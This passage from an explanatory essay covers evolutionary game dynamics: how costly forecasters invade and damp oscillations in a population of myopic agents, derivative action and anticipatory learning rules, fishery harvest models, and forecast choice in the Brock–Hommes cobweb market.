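The invasion took orders of magnitude longer than a single cycle. Under the growth equation, an average net advantage of 0.01 would raise the forecasters' log-odds by only 0.001 per unit of time. Their share would then take about 2,000 time units, or more than a hundred cycles, to grow from one in 70 to one in ten.

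Another simulation used different payoffs, for which the gap is g = 1 + 2z − 5n, where z is the share of L in the whole population. Here r was 0.05, the cost was again 0.005, and forecasters started as one agent in 550. Tilman and colleagues introduced groups of forecasters at evenly spaced times around the myopic cycle. Some groups invaded and others died out. Every successful group led to the same smaller cycle, in which forecasters made up about 15% of the population. Because their share also rises and falls within each cycle, it can take a long time to tell whether an invasion is succeeding.

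These results support two separate claims, that forecasters can invade and that they damp the cycles. Forecasters spread because they switch strategies at better times, which benefits only them. They also reduce the swings, which raises everyone's payoffs. Tilman and colleagues therefore call forecasting a public good, since only forecasters bear the burden of it. The shared benefit doesn't help forecasters compete with myopic agents, who receive it too.

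### Why forecasters do not take over

A population of only forecasters can settle at a steady state if their discount rate is low enough. There, as at any mixed equilibrium, forecasters gain nothing from foresight, so their advantage over myopic agents is −C and any myopic agent that appears will spread.

The two types therefore coexist on a cycle that is smaller than the myopic one but doesn't vanish. The forecasters' share returns to its starting value after each round of this final cycle, so the average benefit of their timing must equal the forecasting cost C, and both types earn the same on average after that cost. The environment has to keep swinging enough for the benefit to match C, so competition between the types can't remove the cycle completely as long as forecasting is costly and myopic agents are present.

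Tilman and colleagues stated their conclusions more cautiously when they published in *Collective Intelligence* in 2023 than they had in their preprint. In the preprint's abstract, forecasters can invade "but not overtake" the population, and they increase the average payoffs of both types. In the published abstract, forecasters "rarely overtake" the population, and forecasting "often increases" average payoffs.

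### Is this really an invasion?

The forecasters in these simulations started from small shares, but there is a limit to how small that share can be.

The limit arises because a forecaster uses its forecast only when it meets another forecaster who plays the other strategy. A lone forecaster never uses its forecast, so it behaves like a myopic agent but has C subtracted from its payoff. If it changes its strategy, it also becomes myopic, because every agent it could copy is myopic.

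A small group's mix of strategies does change, because forecasters who play the better strategy win more recruits from the myopic population. But these recruits respond to current payoffs. Altogether, the log-odds that a forecaster plays L change at the rate

w × (forecast gap) + s(1 − w) × g

where the forecast gap is g plus the extra term. When forecasters are one in 70 and s is 0.1, the forecast gap has a weight of 0.014 and the current gap a weight of 0.099. At one in 550 the weights are 0.002 and 0.100. Only when forecasters make up 15% of the population does the forecast gap have the larger weight, 0.15 against 0.085.

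As w approaches zero, only the current gap is left, and the forecasters' mix follows replicator dynamics at a tenth of the normal speed. The sine-wave example in the previous section showed that a replicator learner gains nothing from timing over a full cycle, whatever its learning rate. The same is true of the myopic residents, so the cycle average of (a − b)(π_L − π_H) is zero, and a sufficiently small group of forecasters dies out for any positive cost.

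Tilman and colleagues found the same thing by simulation. They report that forecasters seem to need a critical mass, and that the population is bistable, so it can stay on the myopic cycle or move to the smaller one, depending on how many forecasters it starts with.

How large must the group be? For the payoffs of the second simulation, the average gain of a small group before the cost is roughly

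(15/r) · w · a(1 − a) · V

where V is the variance of the environment over a cycle. On the myopic cycle V is about 0.05. With r = 0.05 and C = 0.005, a group in which a third play L needs to be about one in 700 of the population before its gain covers the cost. If 90% play L, the group must be closer to one in 300. The simulated groups started at one in 550, between these two thresholds, so it is not surprising that some succeeded and others failed.

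This estimate depends on when the group is introduced. If nearly all the residents play L at that point, so do nearly all the forecasters, and with few H players among them they have little room to shift in response to a forecast. The mix also drifts over later cycles, so the formula isn't enough to settle every case, but it does show that the critical mass is proportional to the cost and to the discount rate, and inversely proportional to the variance of the environment. Halving the size of the swings therefore makes the critical mass four times as large.

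### When forecasters can always use their forecasts

The critical mass depends on an assumption that would not hold for many real forecasters. A fishing crew with a good forecast, for example, can act on it without first meeting another crew that has one. Tilman and colleagues also analysed a hierarchical version of the model, in which each type updates its strategies within its own group, at full speed however small the group is. The two groups then compete on their average current payoffs, after C is subtracted from the forecasters' average. The equation for w is the same as before, but forecasters now use their forecasts from the start.

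Tilman and colleagues simulated this version with the same payoffs as the one-in-550 runs. Forecasters spread much faster, but the long-run behaviour depended on when they arrived. Two starting points led to slightly different cycles. From a third, the population never settled into a simple cycle, and quiet periods alternated with periods of large swings. The researchers suspected there is a continuum of possible long-run orbits, but they had no proof.

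For these payoffs, a conserved quantity explains why the start matters. The gap changes by −5 per unit of n whatever the mix of strategies, so the extra term in the forecast gap is −(5/r) dn/dt. This is the only difference between how the two groups update. Adding it up over time gives

log-odds of L among forecasters − log-odds of L among myopic agents = (5/r)(n₀ − n)

where n₀ is the state of the environment when the forecasters arrived with the residents' mix. In these simulations r was 0.15, so the factor 5/r is about 33. If half the myopic agents play L, only 3% of forecasters do so when n is 0.1 above n₀, and 97% do so when n is 0.1 below it. Forecasters behave almost as if they followed a fixed rule, playing L when the environment is poorer than it was on their arrival and H when it is richer. Because n₀ never drops out of the equation, the moment of arrival can affect the dynamics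 indefinitely. In the running example the gap's dependence on n varies slightly with the mix of strategies, so the relation is only approximate there.

The equation also shows why forecasters need no critical mass in this version if the penalty for forecasting is small enough. For any mix of strategies among the myopic agents, the environment is poorer while L is spreading than while it is declining. Forecasters therefore play L more when it is the better strategy than when it is the worse one. Before the penalty is subtracted, a small group gains on average no matter when it arrives. A group that arrives when n is 0.35 gains roughly 0.3 per unit of time on the myopic cycle, about thirty times the penalty in these simulations.

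Quiet periods probably alternate with large swings because, once forecasters have calmed the environment, their share of the population falls at a rate set by C until there are too few of them to keep it calm.

| | Well-mixed version | Hierarchical version |
|---|---|---|
| When forecasters use their forecasts | When they meet a forecaster who plays the other strategy | Always |
| Growth from an arbitrarily small share | Impossible if forecasting has any cost | Possible if the cost is low enough |
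| Long-run behaviour after an invasion | The same small cycle every time | Depends on when forecasters arrived |
| Type-switching speed s in the simulations | 0.1 | 1 |
| Cost C in the simulations | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The simulations don't isolate how the hierarchical structure affects the speed of invasion. Agents in the hierarchical runs also switched types ten times as fast relative to strategies, which alone would speed up an invasion. But the difference at very small shares doesn't depend on these settings. Whether forecasters that give up some payoff to forecast can invade from an arbitrarily small share depends on whether a rare forecaster can act on its own forecast.

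### What forecasting does for welfare

Tilman and colleagues call the myopic cycle a "catastrophe of the commons" because its average payoff is lower than in an ordinary tragedy of the commons, where agents settle at a steady but inefficient outcome. Forecasters recover most of what the population loses through oscillation. The average payoff of a mixed population can even exceed that of a population made up entirely of forecasters, since C is deducted only from the forecasters' payoffs.

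The ordinary tragedy remains because forecasters move towards the strategy that will give them a higher payoff, which may not be the one that is better for the population. To measure the remaining loss, Tilman and colleagues compared the simulated payoffs with the highest average payoff that an outside authority could sustain by fixing the shares of L and H.

In the running example, the loss is tiny. At the resting point, 56% of the population plays L and the average payoff is 1.62, while the best fixed mix has 52% playing L and a payoff of 1.63. Tilman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a version in which an L player gets 8 instead of 5 against another L player in a poor environment. In that version, 71% play L at the resting point and the average payoff is 1.83, but fixing the share at 56% would raise the payoff to 2.03. Forecasting can bring the population to the resting point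 but not to the higher payoff.

This example is an unusual tragedy of the commons because agents play the low-impact strategy, L, too often. L earns nothing in a rich environment, so L players reduce one another's payoffs by enriching it. In a fishery, we would expect too much fishing instead, but forecasting wouldn't solve that either.

### What other models add

Tilman and colleagues have published their code, but no independent group appears to have repeated their invasion simulations. Most related models assume that everyone in the population decides in the same way, so they can be used to test whether foresight changes a cycle, but not whether it would spread.

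In *Resource-harvester cycles caused by delayed knowledge of the harvested population state*, Adamson and Hilker (2020) modelled harvesters who all extrapolate the size of a fish stock or similar resource. Moderate foresight damped the cycles, but looking too far ahead brought them back. Tilman and colleagues found no such reversal, and they suggest this is because their forecasters update continuously. Adamson and Hilker's harvesters also update their predictions, but only once a season, so this explanation holds only if the wait between updates causes the cycles to return. The models also differ in how the resource grows and in how agents respond to profit.

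Adamson and Hilker point out that gathering and sharing information about a stock is costly, and that individual harvesters have little reason to pay for it. In the model by Tilman and colleagues, forecasters do have a reason to pay, because only an agent that pays for a forecast can act on it. If everyone could see the forecast for free, paying for it would give no one an advantage.

Adamson and Hilker also warn that prediction may make a tragedy of the commons worse, because a harvester who expects a stock to collapse may take as much as possible before others do. Tilman and colleagues chose payoffs that rule this out. In their model L does better in a poor environment, so forecasters who see the environment declining switch to L. Their damping result therefore depends on restraint doing better than heavy harvesting when the resource is scarce. If heavy harvesting did better, the same forecast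 could speed up the decline.

Two more recent models also change the decision rule for the whole population. *The madness of people* (2023) studies games with environmental feedback and replaces replicator dynamics with logit learning, which gives agents some rationality. In Yoshioka's *Forward-looking evolutionary game dynamics subject to exploration cost* (2026), agents maximise a forward-looking utility, subject to a cost for updating their actions. Yoshioka proves that these dynamics have a unique solution under certain conditions. A model in which such agents compete with myopic ones would also need a unique solution.

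Agents might not need forecasts if they can observe the present state of the environment. Patra, Das Bairagya and Chakraborty (2025), in *Bayesian eco-evolutionary game dynamics*, studied harvesters who see the state of a resource through a noisy signal and classify it as depleted or replete. A strategy specifies how hard to harvest in each case. In every stable outcome, the whole population harvests lightly when the resource looks depleted and heavily when it looks replete. The resource then follows a single equation in one variable, so it can't cycle. The agents reach a steady state by responding to what they see now, without predicting anything.

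A steady state can still be bad, because the resource may settle at zero. Patra and colleagues found that noise can either cause or prevent this. Suppose agents call the resource replete when it appears to be above a fraction n_c of its maximum. When the signal is almost pure noise, the resource recovers fully if light harvesters restore it at more than (1 − n_c)/n_c times the rate at which heavy harvesters deplete it, and otherwise it collapses. This ratio falls from 1 at n_c = 0.5 to 1/4 at n_c = 0.8, because more agents believe the resource is depleted and hold back.

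Even randomness in the environment can damp a cycle. Chen, Guan and Wu (2026), in *Fluctuating resource availability stabilizes coexistence beyond the oscillatory tragedy of the commons*, modelled a resource whose usable amount fluctuates randomly around its normal level, as it might with temperature or humidity. They found that these fluctuations can stabilise a mix of strategies and suppress the oscillations, and they derived a condition on the payoffs and the feedback for when more noise helps. So if the environment is calmer in a population that contains forecasters, that is weak evidence that the forecasters calmed it. Forecasters would also find it harder to invade a population that noise had already calmed, because they benefit from swings that follow a trend, and random fluctuations have no trend to extrapolate.

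## Why does prediction damp a cycle, and when does it fail?

Forecasters calm a cycle much as a shock absorber stops a car from bouncing. After a bump, a car body on springs alone returns to its normal height at speed and overshoots. A shock absorber resists the body's movement, whatever its height. Control engineers get the same effect from derivative action, in which a controller responds to a quantity's rate of change (its derivative) as well as its level.

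Myopic populations overshoot because their behaviour lags behind the environment. Derivative action, which means responding to a quantity's rate of change, can cancel some of that lag. When a quantity oscillates, its rate of change peaks a quarter of a cycle before the quantity does, so a response to the rate of change comes earlier than a response to the level.

### Forecasting as friction

In the game with a low-impact strategy L and a high-impact strategy H, let u be a small displacement of the environment from its resting value of 0.56. The two linearised equations combine into one:

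u″ − (trace) u′ + (determinant) u = 0

This is also the equation for the height of a car on its springs. The determinant corresponds to the stiffness of the springs, and minus the trace corresponds to the friction. A myopic population has a trace of +0.30, so its friction is negative and each swing is larger than the last.

If everyone forecasts with a discount rate r of 0.15, their forecasts add a term proportional to the environment's rate of change. Without forecasting, a small rise in z, the share playing L, makes z increase at 0.60 times the rise. With forecasting, it makes z decrease at 2.63 times the rise, because more L players make the environment improve, and an improving environment favours H. The trace becomes −2.63 − 0.30 = −2.93. The determinant is still 0.30, because forecasting adds damping without changing the restoring force.

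A small disturbance now dies away without oscillating. Much less foresight would also damp the cycle, because the trace is negative for any r below about 1.6. At r = 1.6, forecasters look only 0.6 time units ahead on average, while the cycle lasts 12.

Looking further ahead than necessary slows the recovery. A disturbance fades at a rate of about 0.54 per unit of time when r is 0.35, but at 0.11 when r is 0.15 and 0.03 when r is 0.05. Forecasters resist every movement of the environment, including its movement back to the resting point, so a population with very long horizons returns there slowly.

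### How many forecasters are enough?

In the hierarchical version of the model by Tilman and colleagues, forecasters always use their forecasts, however few they are. If their share of the population is held at f, and both types play L equally often at the resting point, the trace is

0.30 − 3.23f

It reaches zero at f = 0.093, so forecasters need to be only about 9% of the population to stabilise the resting point. Each forecaster reacts so strongly to a trend that a small minority can offset everyone else's tendency to follow the crowd.

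The required share depends on the assumption about equal play. If 90% of the forecasters already play L, the group has less room to shift its mix, and the share rises to about 20%.

A stable resting point also doesn't guarantee that a population already on a large cycle will come to rest. For the payoffs of the one-in-550 simulations, the same calculation in the well-mixed version gives a threshold of about 10%, but a small cycle persisted in those simulations with forecasters at about 15%. The forecasters may have been bunched on one strategy, or the cycle may have survived around a stable resting point.

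Once the system is at rest, a forecast has no value, so selection reduces the share of forecasters and weakens the damping. The log-odds of being a forecaster fall at a rate of sC, where s is the speed of type switching and C is the forecasting cost. With s = 1 and C = 0.01, the settings of the hierarchical simulations, a share of 15% falls to the 9% threshold in about 54 time units. Below the threshold, disturbances grow again, but slowly at first. A very small one takes another 63 time units to grow tenfold, and by then the forecasters' share is down to about 5%.

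Small swings are enough to make forecasting worthwhile again. Near the resting point, the forecasters' average gain from better timing is roughly 44 times the variance of the environment, so a swing of about 0.02 either side of 0.56 offsets a forecasting penalty of 0.01. But because the share of forecasters responds late, the swings can grow well past that size before enough forecasters return. This fits the alternation of quiet and turbulent periods in one of the hierarchical simulations.

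### Derivative action in games between two learners

The same remedy works when learners react to each other and there is no environment. Shamma and Arslan (2005), in *Dynamic fictitious play, dynamic gradient play, and distributed convergence to Nash equilibria*, studied players who see each other's actions but don't know each other's payoffs. They added derivative action to two standard learning rules: fictitious play, in which a player responds to the opponent's average past behaviour, and gradient play, in which a player shifts towards actions that currently give a higher payoff.

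Shamma and Arslan showed that convergence to a Nash equilibrium (a state in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone) is always achievable if players can measure the derivative exactly. Real players have to estimate a trend from past observations. With approximate derivatives, the modified rules can still converge in some games where the original rules don't. Their simulations converged in the Shapley and Jordan games, two well-known examples where simpler learning rules fail to converge.

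Matching pennies is a numerical example. The first player wants the coins to match and the second wants them to differ, so in equilibrium both play heads half the time. Let x and y be how far the first and second players' chances of playing heads are above 50%, in percentage points, with negative values meaning below 50%. In each round, the first player adds half of y to x, and the second subtracts half of x from y.

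If the first player starts at 60% heads and the second at 50%, they are at 60% and 45% after one round, and at 57.5% and 40% after two. Their combined distance from equilibrium, √(x² + y²), where x and y are their distances from 50%, has then grown from 10 to 12.5 points. It keeps growing by 12% a round because each player responds to where the other was in the previous round.

An optimistic learner instead extrapolates by adding the opponent's latest change to their latest position, and responds to the result. After two rounds, a pair of optimistic learners plays heads with probabilities of 55% and 40%, because the first player has already reacted to the second's move towards tails. In the extragradient method, which Korpelevich proposed in the 1970s, both players work out where an ordinary step would take them, then step from their original positions using the payoffs at that trial point.

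| Learners | Distance after 10 rounds (start: 10) | Long-run change per round |
|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary | 30.5 | +12% |
| One ordinary, one optimistic | 20.3 | +5% |
| Both extragradient | 3.5 | −10% |
| Both optimistic | 2.4 | −29% |

One optimistic learner slows the spiral here but doesn't stop it. If that learner extrapolates twice as far and both players cut their step from 0.5 to 0.3, the swings shrink by about 4% a round. With the smaller step, two ordinary learners would still spiral outward by about 4% a round. A single player who anticipates can therefore calm the game for both, as a minority of forecasters can calm an environment.

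Prediction makes the cycle worse if the steps are large enough. Two optimistic learners stop converging once the step exceeds about 0.58. At 0.7, their distance from equilibrium grows by 29% a round, compared with 22% for ordinary learners, because each correction is so large that it creates a bigger error, which the next extrapolation magnifies.

Extragradient learners also need information that optimistic learners don't. An optimistic learner only has to remember its last payoffs, but an extragradient learner's trial step requires the payoffs at a point neither player has reached. The players must either try that point together or predict each other's updates, which brings them close to learning-aware agents.

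Anticipation can also help in larger games. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* modifies fictitious play and proves that, in certain classes of games, the new version converges at the best possible rate, with an error proportional to 1/t after t rounds. The new version also outperformed the original in numerical tests across a variety of games, but its worst-case guarantee is the same.

### When extrapolating payoffs makes the cycle worse

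Anticipation stabilises matching pennies, but it can make the game with L and H less stable. If everyone uses anticipatory replicator dynamics, the rule that extrapolates payoffs, with both of its parameters at 1, a small disturbance near the resting point grows at a rate of 0.22 per unit of time, compared with 0.15 in the myopic population.

In this game, L becomes less attractive as the environment improves, but more attractive as more agents play it. An environmental forecaster assumes that the mix of strategies will stay the same, so it extrapolates only the first effect, which corrects the cycle. A payoff extrapolator can't separate the two effects. When L's payoff rises because others are switching to L, the extrapolator expects a further rise and switches too, which helps cause that rise.

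Payoff extrapolation can still stabilise this game, but only for a narrow range of horizons. The horizon must be long enough to capture the environmental correction but short enough that the crowd effect does not dominate. With perfect trend measurement, it must be between about 1.0 and 1.7 time units. With realistic smoothing, the rule must also track payoffs quickly. At a horizon of 1.2, the population comes to rest with a tracking speed λ of 20, but not with a speed of 10.

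In this case, anticipatory learners could spread through a myopic population while they are rare, and then make its resting point less stable once they are common. They could spread because a lone anticipatory learner earns at least as much in total as the replicator learners around it. The stability calculation applies only near the resting point, so it doesn't establish whether the full-sized cycle would also grow.

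Anticipatory learners are safer in contractive games, in which a strategy's relative payoff falls as agents switch to it. The L and H game isn't contractive, because agents do better by following the crowd. Abdelraouf and colleagues study a broad class of rules, including anticipatory replicator dynamics, that add an extra response to the running total of payoffs. They ask when such a rule is guaranteed to stabilise the mixed equilibrium of every strictly contractive game.

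The answer depends on whether the extra response is passive. It is passive if, when the rule's payoff swings at any steady speed, the part of the extra response that rises and falls in step with the payoff is never negative. Earlier work showed that a strict version of this condition guarantees local stability. Abdelraouf and colleagues proved that passivity is also necessary, because for any rule that lacks it they can construct a strictly contractive game with an unstable equilibrium.

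Their example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors. The extra response passes payoffs through two stages of smoothing, so it arrives late and pushes against the payoff whenever a cycle is shorter than about 4.4 time units. Plain replicator dynamics would settle in this game, with disturbances fading at a rate of 0.075, but the late response makes them grow at 0.05. Anticipatory replicator dynamics, with both parameters at 1, would make them fade at about 0.5. Adding memory to a learner can damp cycles or amplify them, depending on whether the memory makes the response earlier or later.

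### Equilibria that no anticipation can hold

Friction can't keep a ball on top of a hill. Some mixed equilibria are like hilltops, in that a small departure in one direction reinforces itself without ever turning back. Abdelraouf and colleagues give an example with three strategies:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 earns | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Strategy 2 earns | −2 | 1 | 1 |
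| Strategy 3 earns | 1 | 1 | −2 |

With a third of the population on each strategy, all three earn zero. If 1% of the population moves from strategy 2 to strategy 1, strategy 1 earns 0.03 and strategy 2 loses 0.03, so more agents follow. The departure from equal shares grows at a rate of 1 under replicator dynamics. It grows faster, at 1.62, under anticipatory replicator dynamics with both parameters at 1, because extrapolating a runaway trend speeds it up.

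No extra response can fix this if it settles down when payoffs do and doesn't react to them instantaneously. If payoff differences grow exponentially at a rate s, their running total is their current value times 1/s, and the extra response is that value times some amount g(s). The sum of 1/s and g(s) is very large for very slow growth and close to zero for very fast growth. At some rate in between, it must equal 1, the value at which the departure sustains itself in this game. For the anticipatory rule, this happens at s = 1.62, where 1/s is 0.62 and g(s) is 0.38.

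This seems to contradict a 2025 result. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* proves that if a finite game has an isolated, fully mixed equilibrium that meets a mild regularity condition, some learning rules converge to it when play starts nearby. The players don't need to know each other's payoffs, and the rules still work if the payoffs change slightly.

The two results are consistent because the 2025 theorem allows many more rules. Each player can have a different rule designed for the particular game, and the rule's internal memory may be unstable, meaning that it can keep growing even when payoffs are constant. The class studied by Abdelraouf and colleagues excludes rules with unstable memory, and *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* also shows that some mixed equilibria can't be learned without unstable memory.

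A learner with unstable memory may never settle on the best action, even if payoffs become constant. The equilibrium may also pay less than ordinary learners would earn without the rule. When two players each earn 1 for choosing the same action and 0 otherwise, the mixed equilibrium is to choose at random, which earns 0.5 on average. Ordinary learners leave this equilibrium and soon earn 1, so a rule that holds them there makes them worse off.

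No single set of learning rules works in every game. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* constructs two four-player games with the same payoff matrices and the same mixed equilibrium. In one game, each player's payoff depends on the next player in a ring. In the other, the players form two pairs. Any set of rules that converges to the equilibrium in one game fails in the other, because changing who affects whom reverses the sign of the determinant, and stability requires the same sign in both. Anticipatory replicator dynamics can reach the equilibrium in the ring but not in the pairs. Forecasting leaves the determinant unchanged in the L and H game, so forecasters can succeed there only because it was already positive.

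We can escape these limits by accepting an approximate equilibrium. Abdelraouf and colleagues show that exponential replicator dynamics, which gives old payoffs less and less weight, can stabilise some resting state in any game with smooth payoffs. Agents at that state favour better-paying strategies only moderately, so it only approximates a Nash equilibrium. If agents react more strongly to payoffs, the state moves closer to a Nash equilibrium but can become unstable again.

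Forgetting would calm the L and H game even without foresight. If myopic agents let old payoffs fade at a rate of 0.35, a memory of about three time units, the trace becomes slightly negative and the population can settle with about 55% playing L. L still earns about 0.065 more than H there, so the agents miss a small gain.

### Old information and long horizons

The forecasters in the L and H game see the environment as it is now, but real harvesters often don't. Adamson and Hilker cite an estimate that fisheries managers typically act on data at least two years old, and they built a model to see whether prediction can make up for the delay.

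In the model, a stock grows from season to season, and harvesters increase or reduce their effort depending on profit. They know only what the stock was τ seasons ago, so they add s times the latest change they know of to that figure and act on the result. When s equals τ, they are estimating the current stock, and they predict the future stock only when s is larger than τ.

For a stock that grows by about 10% a season when small and unfished, cycles died out if harvesters had current information. Delaying that information by one season produced large, lasting cycles in which harvesters almost exhausted the stock, then left it alone for long periods. Extrapolating the delayed information one season ahead damped the cycles again, though more slowly than current information did.

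| Information delay | Horizons that removed the cycles |
|---|---|
| 1 season | Just over 1 season to about 10 |
| 3 seasons | From almost 3 seasons, with a lower upper limit than for a 1-season delay |
| 4 seasons | None |

In the first case, the cycles came back when harvesters looked more than about ten seasons ahead, but they were much smaller than with no foresight. With a delay of four seasons, foresight couldn't remove the cycles but did stop the stock from falling so low. Foresight worked less well for fast-growing stocks. When an unfished stock could grow by about 170% a season, no horizon could remove the cycles even with a two-season delay, and harvesters who looked more than seven seasons ahead exhausted the stock.

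Tilman and colleagues found no horizon that was too long, which they put down to continuous updating. We can test this explanation by adding a delay to their model. Suppose everyone is a forecaster and sees current payoffs immediately, but measures the environment's trend some time late. The resting point of the L and H game is then stable for these average horizons (1/r):

| Delay in measuring the trend | Average horizons that stabilise the resting point |
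|---|---|
| 0 | Anything above 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 to 5.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 to 2.3 |
| More than 1.2 | None |

The delay brings back the whole pattern that Adamson and Hilker found, including an upper limit on the horizon and a delay beyond which no horizon works. With r = 0.15 (an average horizon of 6.7), a delay of 0.45 time units, less than 4% of a cycle, is enough to destabilise the resting point.

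This supports Tilman and colleagues' explanation. Friction is harmless, however strong, as long as it always opposes the current movement. When it arrives late, it sometimes pushes in the same direction as the movement, and a longer horizon strengthens that push. Harvesters who update once a season respond with a delay even if their data are fresh, because each decision stands until the next season. Adamson and Hilker found that an overly long horizon can destabilise a stock even when information isn't delayed.

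Whether a prediction horizon is too long depends on how quickly the environment changes. Adamson and Hilker point to a climate model by Bury and colleagues (2019), in which people also extrapolated the temperature trend linearly. Longer horizons lowered peak warming, as we might expect in a system that changes slowly.

### Forecast errors and shared forecasts

Even a quite inaccurate forecast can damp a cycle if it moves agents in the right direction at the right time.

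A model that predicts more accurately can also lead to worse decisions. Boettiger (2022), in *The Forecast Trap*, simulated a manager who had to balance fishing against the protection of cormorants, using one of two simplified models of the ecosystem. The first predicted the numbers of bass and cormorants accurately, but the harvest policy based on it achieved only 38% of the best possible result. The second predicted them poorly but led to a nearly optimal policy.

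In a simpler example with a single fish stock, Boettiger started the manager with 99% confidence in the model that led to the better policy and let the manager learn from each year's data. The manager soon switched to the other model, whose policy kept the stock low. That model's predictions were accurate at those levels, so the manager saw no evidence that a larger stock and a larger catch were possible. These simulations have a single decision-maker, so they can't show whether forecasters would spread, but they show why we shouldn't judge a population's forecasts by accuracy alone.

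Extrapolation magnifies random errors. Suppose forecasters measure the environment twice, one time unit apart, with a typical error of 0.01 each time. The estimated trend is then off by about 0.014, and projecting it 6.7 time units ahead produces an error of 0.09 in the predicted environment. Near the resting point, where each strategy earns only 1.6, that error changes the expected payoff gap by about 0.6.

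Forecast errors affect the population mainly when forecasters share them. If each forecaster takes its own measurements, about as many overestimate the trend as underestimate it, so in a large population the errors nearly cancel. Errors in an estimate that everyone relies on don't cancel, and they push the whole population back and forth. For rapid shared errors of a given size, the environment varies least when forecasters look about 1.2 time units ahead. Its variance is three times as large at a horizon of 6.7 and eight times as large at 20, even when information arrives without delay.

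A constant shared error does less damage to stability. If all forecasters believe the environment is improving by 0.005 per unit of time when it is steady, they play H too often. The population still settles, but the resting point moves from 0.56 to about 0.51.

Even an error-free shared forecast can lead everyone to the wrong choice if they all act on it at once. In the earlier case, 80% of the population plays L and the environment is at 0.6 and improving. The forecast favours H because it assumes that the mix of strategies will last. If a quarter of the L players switch, the environment stops improving. If all of them switch, it starts to decline towards zero, where L is the better strategy, so everyone who followed the forecast has chosen wrongly.

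The forecasters in Tilman and colleagues' model all make the same forecast, but they avoid this because they switch gradually, as they meet and compare strategies. In the case above, the share playing L would begin to fall at about 0.38 per unit of time, and the forecast would change along with it. Adamson and Hilker give the whole fleet one level of effort, which follows one forecast and changes once a season. Their results therefore describe a forecast that is both shared and delayed. They don't show whether a fleet could look further ahead before the cycles returned if its crews made separate forecasts or acted on them at different times.

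## Can competition between costly and cheap forecasts create its own instability?

In the game with L and H, the share of forecasters changed slowly, over many cycles. Economists have studied a faster kind of competition, in which everyone decides each season whether a forecast is worth its price. As in the L and H game, people stop paying for forecasts once conditions are calm, and then the calm ends. Depending on how people choose, the market can settle, follow a small regular cycle or become chaotic, meaning that it fluctuates irregularly and tiny differences at the start soon become large.

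### A market that overshoots

The usual setting is the cobweb market, a textbook model of price cycles in hogs and corn. A crop takes a season to grow, so farmers decide how much to plant before they know what it will sell for. After a high price they plant a lot, and the big harvest pushes the price down. They then plant little, and the price goes up again.

In *A Rational Route to Randomness*, Brock and Hommes (1997) let farmers choose between two forecasts. Farmers can assume the last price will hold, which costs nothing, or pay C for a perfect forecast of the next price. A perfect forecast has to account for what all the other farmers expect, which is one reason to think it would be expensive.

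Consumers demand a − dp at price p, and a farmer who expects the price pᵉ produces s·pᵉ. If a share n of farmers bought the forecast, supply equals demand when

a − d·pₜ = n·s·pₜ + (1 − n)·s·pₜ₋₁

The price has one resting point, a/(d + s). Let x be the distance of the price from it. Then

xₜ = −[(1 − n)s / (d + ns)] · xₜ₋₁

The minus sign makes the price alternate between high and low, and the bracket determines whether the swings grow. *Heterogeneous Agent Models* (Hommes, 2005) uses d = 0.5 and s = 1.35. If nobody buys the forecast, the bracket is 2.7, so each season's deviation is 2.7 times as large as the last. If everybody buys it, the bracket is zero and the price goes straight to its resting point. The bracket equals 1 when n is about 0.31, so the market is unstable when fewer than about 31% of farmers buy.

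### How farmers choose a forecast

With the production costs in this model, a forecast that is wrong by e lowers a farmer's profit by (s/2)e². The perfect forecast is never wrong, and the free one is wrong by exactly the latest change in price. A buyer's advantage is therefore

(s/2)(pₜ − pₜ₋₁)² − C

With C = 1, the forecast pays for itself if the price moves by more than about 1.22.

After each season, farmers look at this advantage and choose a forecast for the next season. The share who buy is

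n = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × advantage))

where β is the intensity of choice, a measure of how strongly farmers respond to a difference in profit. If buying was better by 1, half of them buy when β is 0, 73% when it is 1 and 99% when it is 5.

At the resting price the forecast adds nothing to profit, so farmers who buy it are worse off by its cost, C. The share who buy it anyway is 50% when the intensity β is 0, and it falls below the 31% needed for stability once β exceeds about 0.78. A market with a lower β is stable only because enough farmers pay little attention to profit and keep buying a forecast they don't need.

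If the perfect forecast is free, the market is stable however eagerly farmers switch between forecasts. A free perfect forecast never does worse than using the last price as a forecast, so at least half of the farmers always use it, and each deviation from the equilibrium price is at most 57% as large as the one before. But at any positive cost C, the market becomes unstable once the intensity of switching exceeds 0.78/C.

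Just above the critical intensity, the market settles into a two-season cycle. At an intensity of β = 2, for example, the price alternates between 0.48 above its resting point and 0.48 below it, and exactly the critical 31% of farmers buy the forecast each season. The cycle becomes unstable at an intensity of about 2.4, and Hommes finds chaos at an intensity of 5.

### One round at high intensity

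Suppose β is 5 and the price starts 0.05 above its resting point. The equations give this sequence:

| Season | Price, relative to resting point | What a perfect forecast was worth | Share who buy one for the next season |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.05 | – | 0.7% |
| 1 | −0.13 | 0.02 | 0.7% |
| 2 | +0.35 | 0.15 | 1.4% |
| 3 | −0.89 | 1.03 | 53% |
| 4 | +0.46 | 1.22 | 75% |
| 5 | −0.10 | 0.21 | 1.9% |
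| 6 | +0.25 | 0.08 | 1.0% |
| 7 | −0.66 | 0.56 | 9.9% |
| 8 | +1.26 | 2.48 | 99.9% |
| 9 | −0.0006 | 1.07 | 59% |
| 10 | +0.0002 | 0.00 | 0.7% |

At first almost everyone uses the free forecast, because the paid one would hardly improve on it. With so few farmers buying the paid forecast, the market price diverges, and by season 3 errors in the free forecast cost farmers more than 1. Half of the farmers switch to the paid forecast, rising to three-quarters, and the price swings shrink. By season 5 the paid forecast is no longer worth its price, and almost everyone has gone back to the free one.

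The next round differs because the price starts from a different place. This time the swings reach 1.26 before farmers respond. Nearly all of them then respond together, pushing the price to within a thousandth of its resting point, and it takes another eight seasons to stray by more than half a unit. A stronger correction is followed by a longer calm, and small differences in the price determine how strong the next correction is.

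Most of the farmers who buy do so too late. The 75% who buy after season 4 pay 1 for information worth 0.21, and the 59% who buy after season 9 get nothing. On average over these ten seasons, buyers paid 1 for information worth 0.71. A farmer who bought every season would have done worse than one who never bought. Farmers in this model return to forecasting because it did well last season, even when it loses on average.

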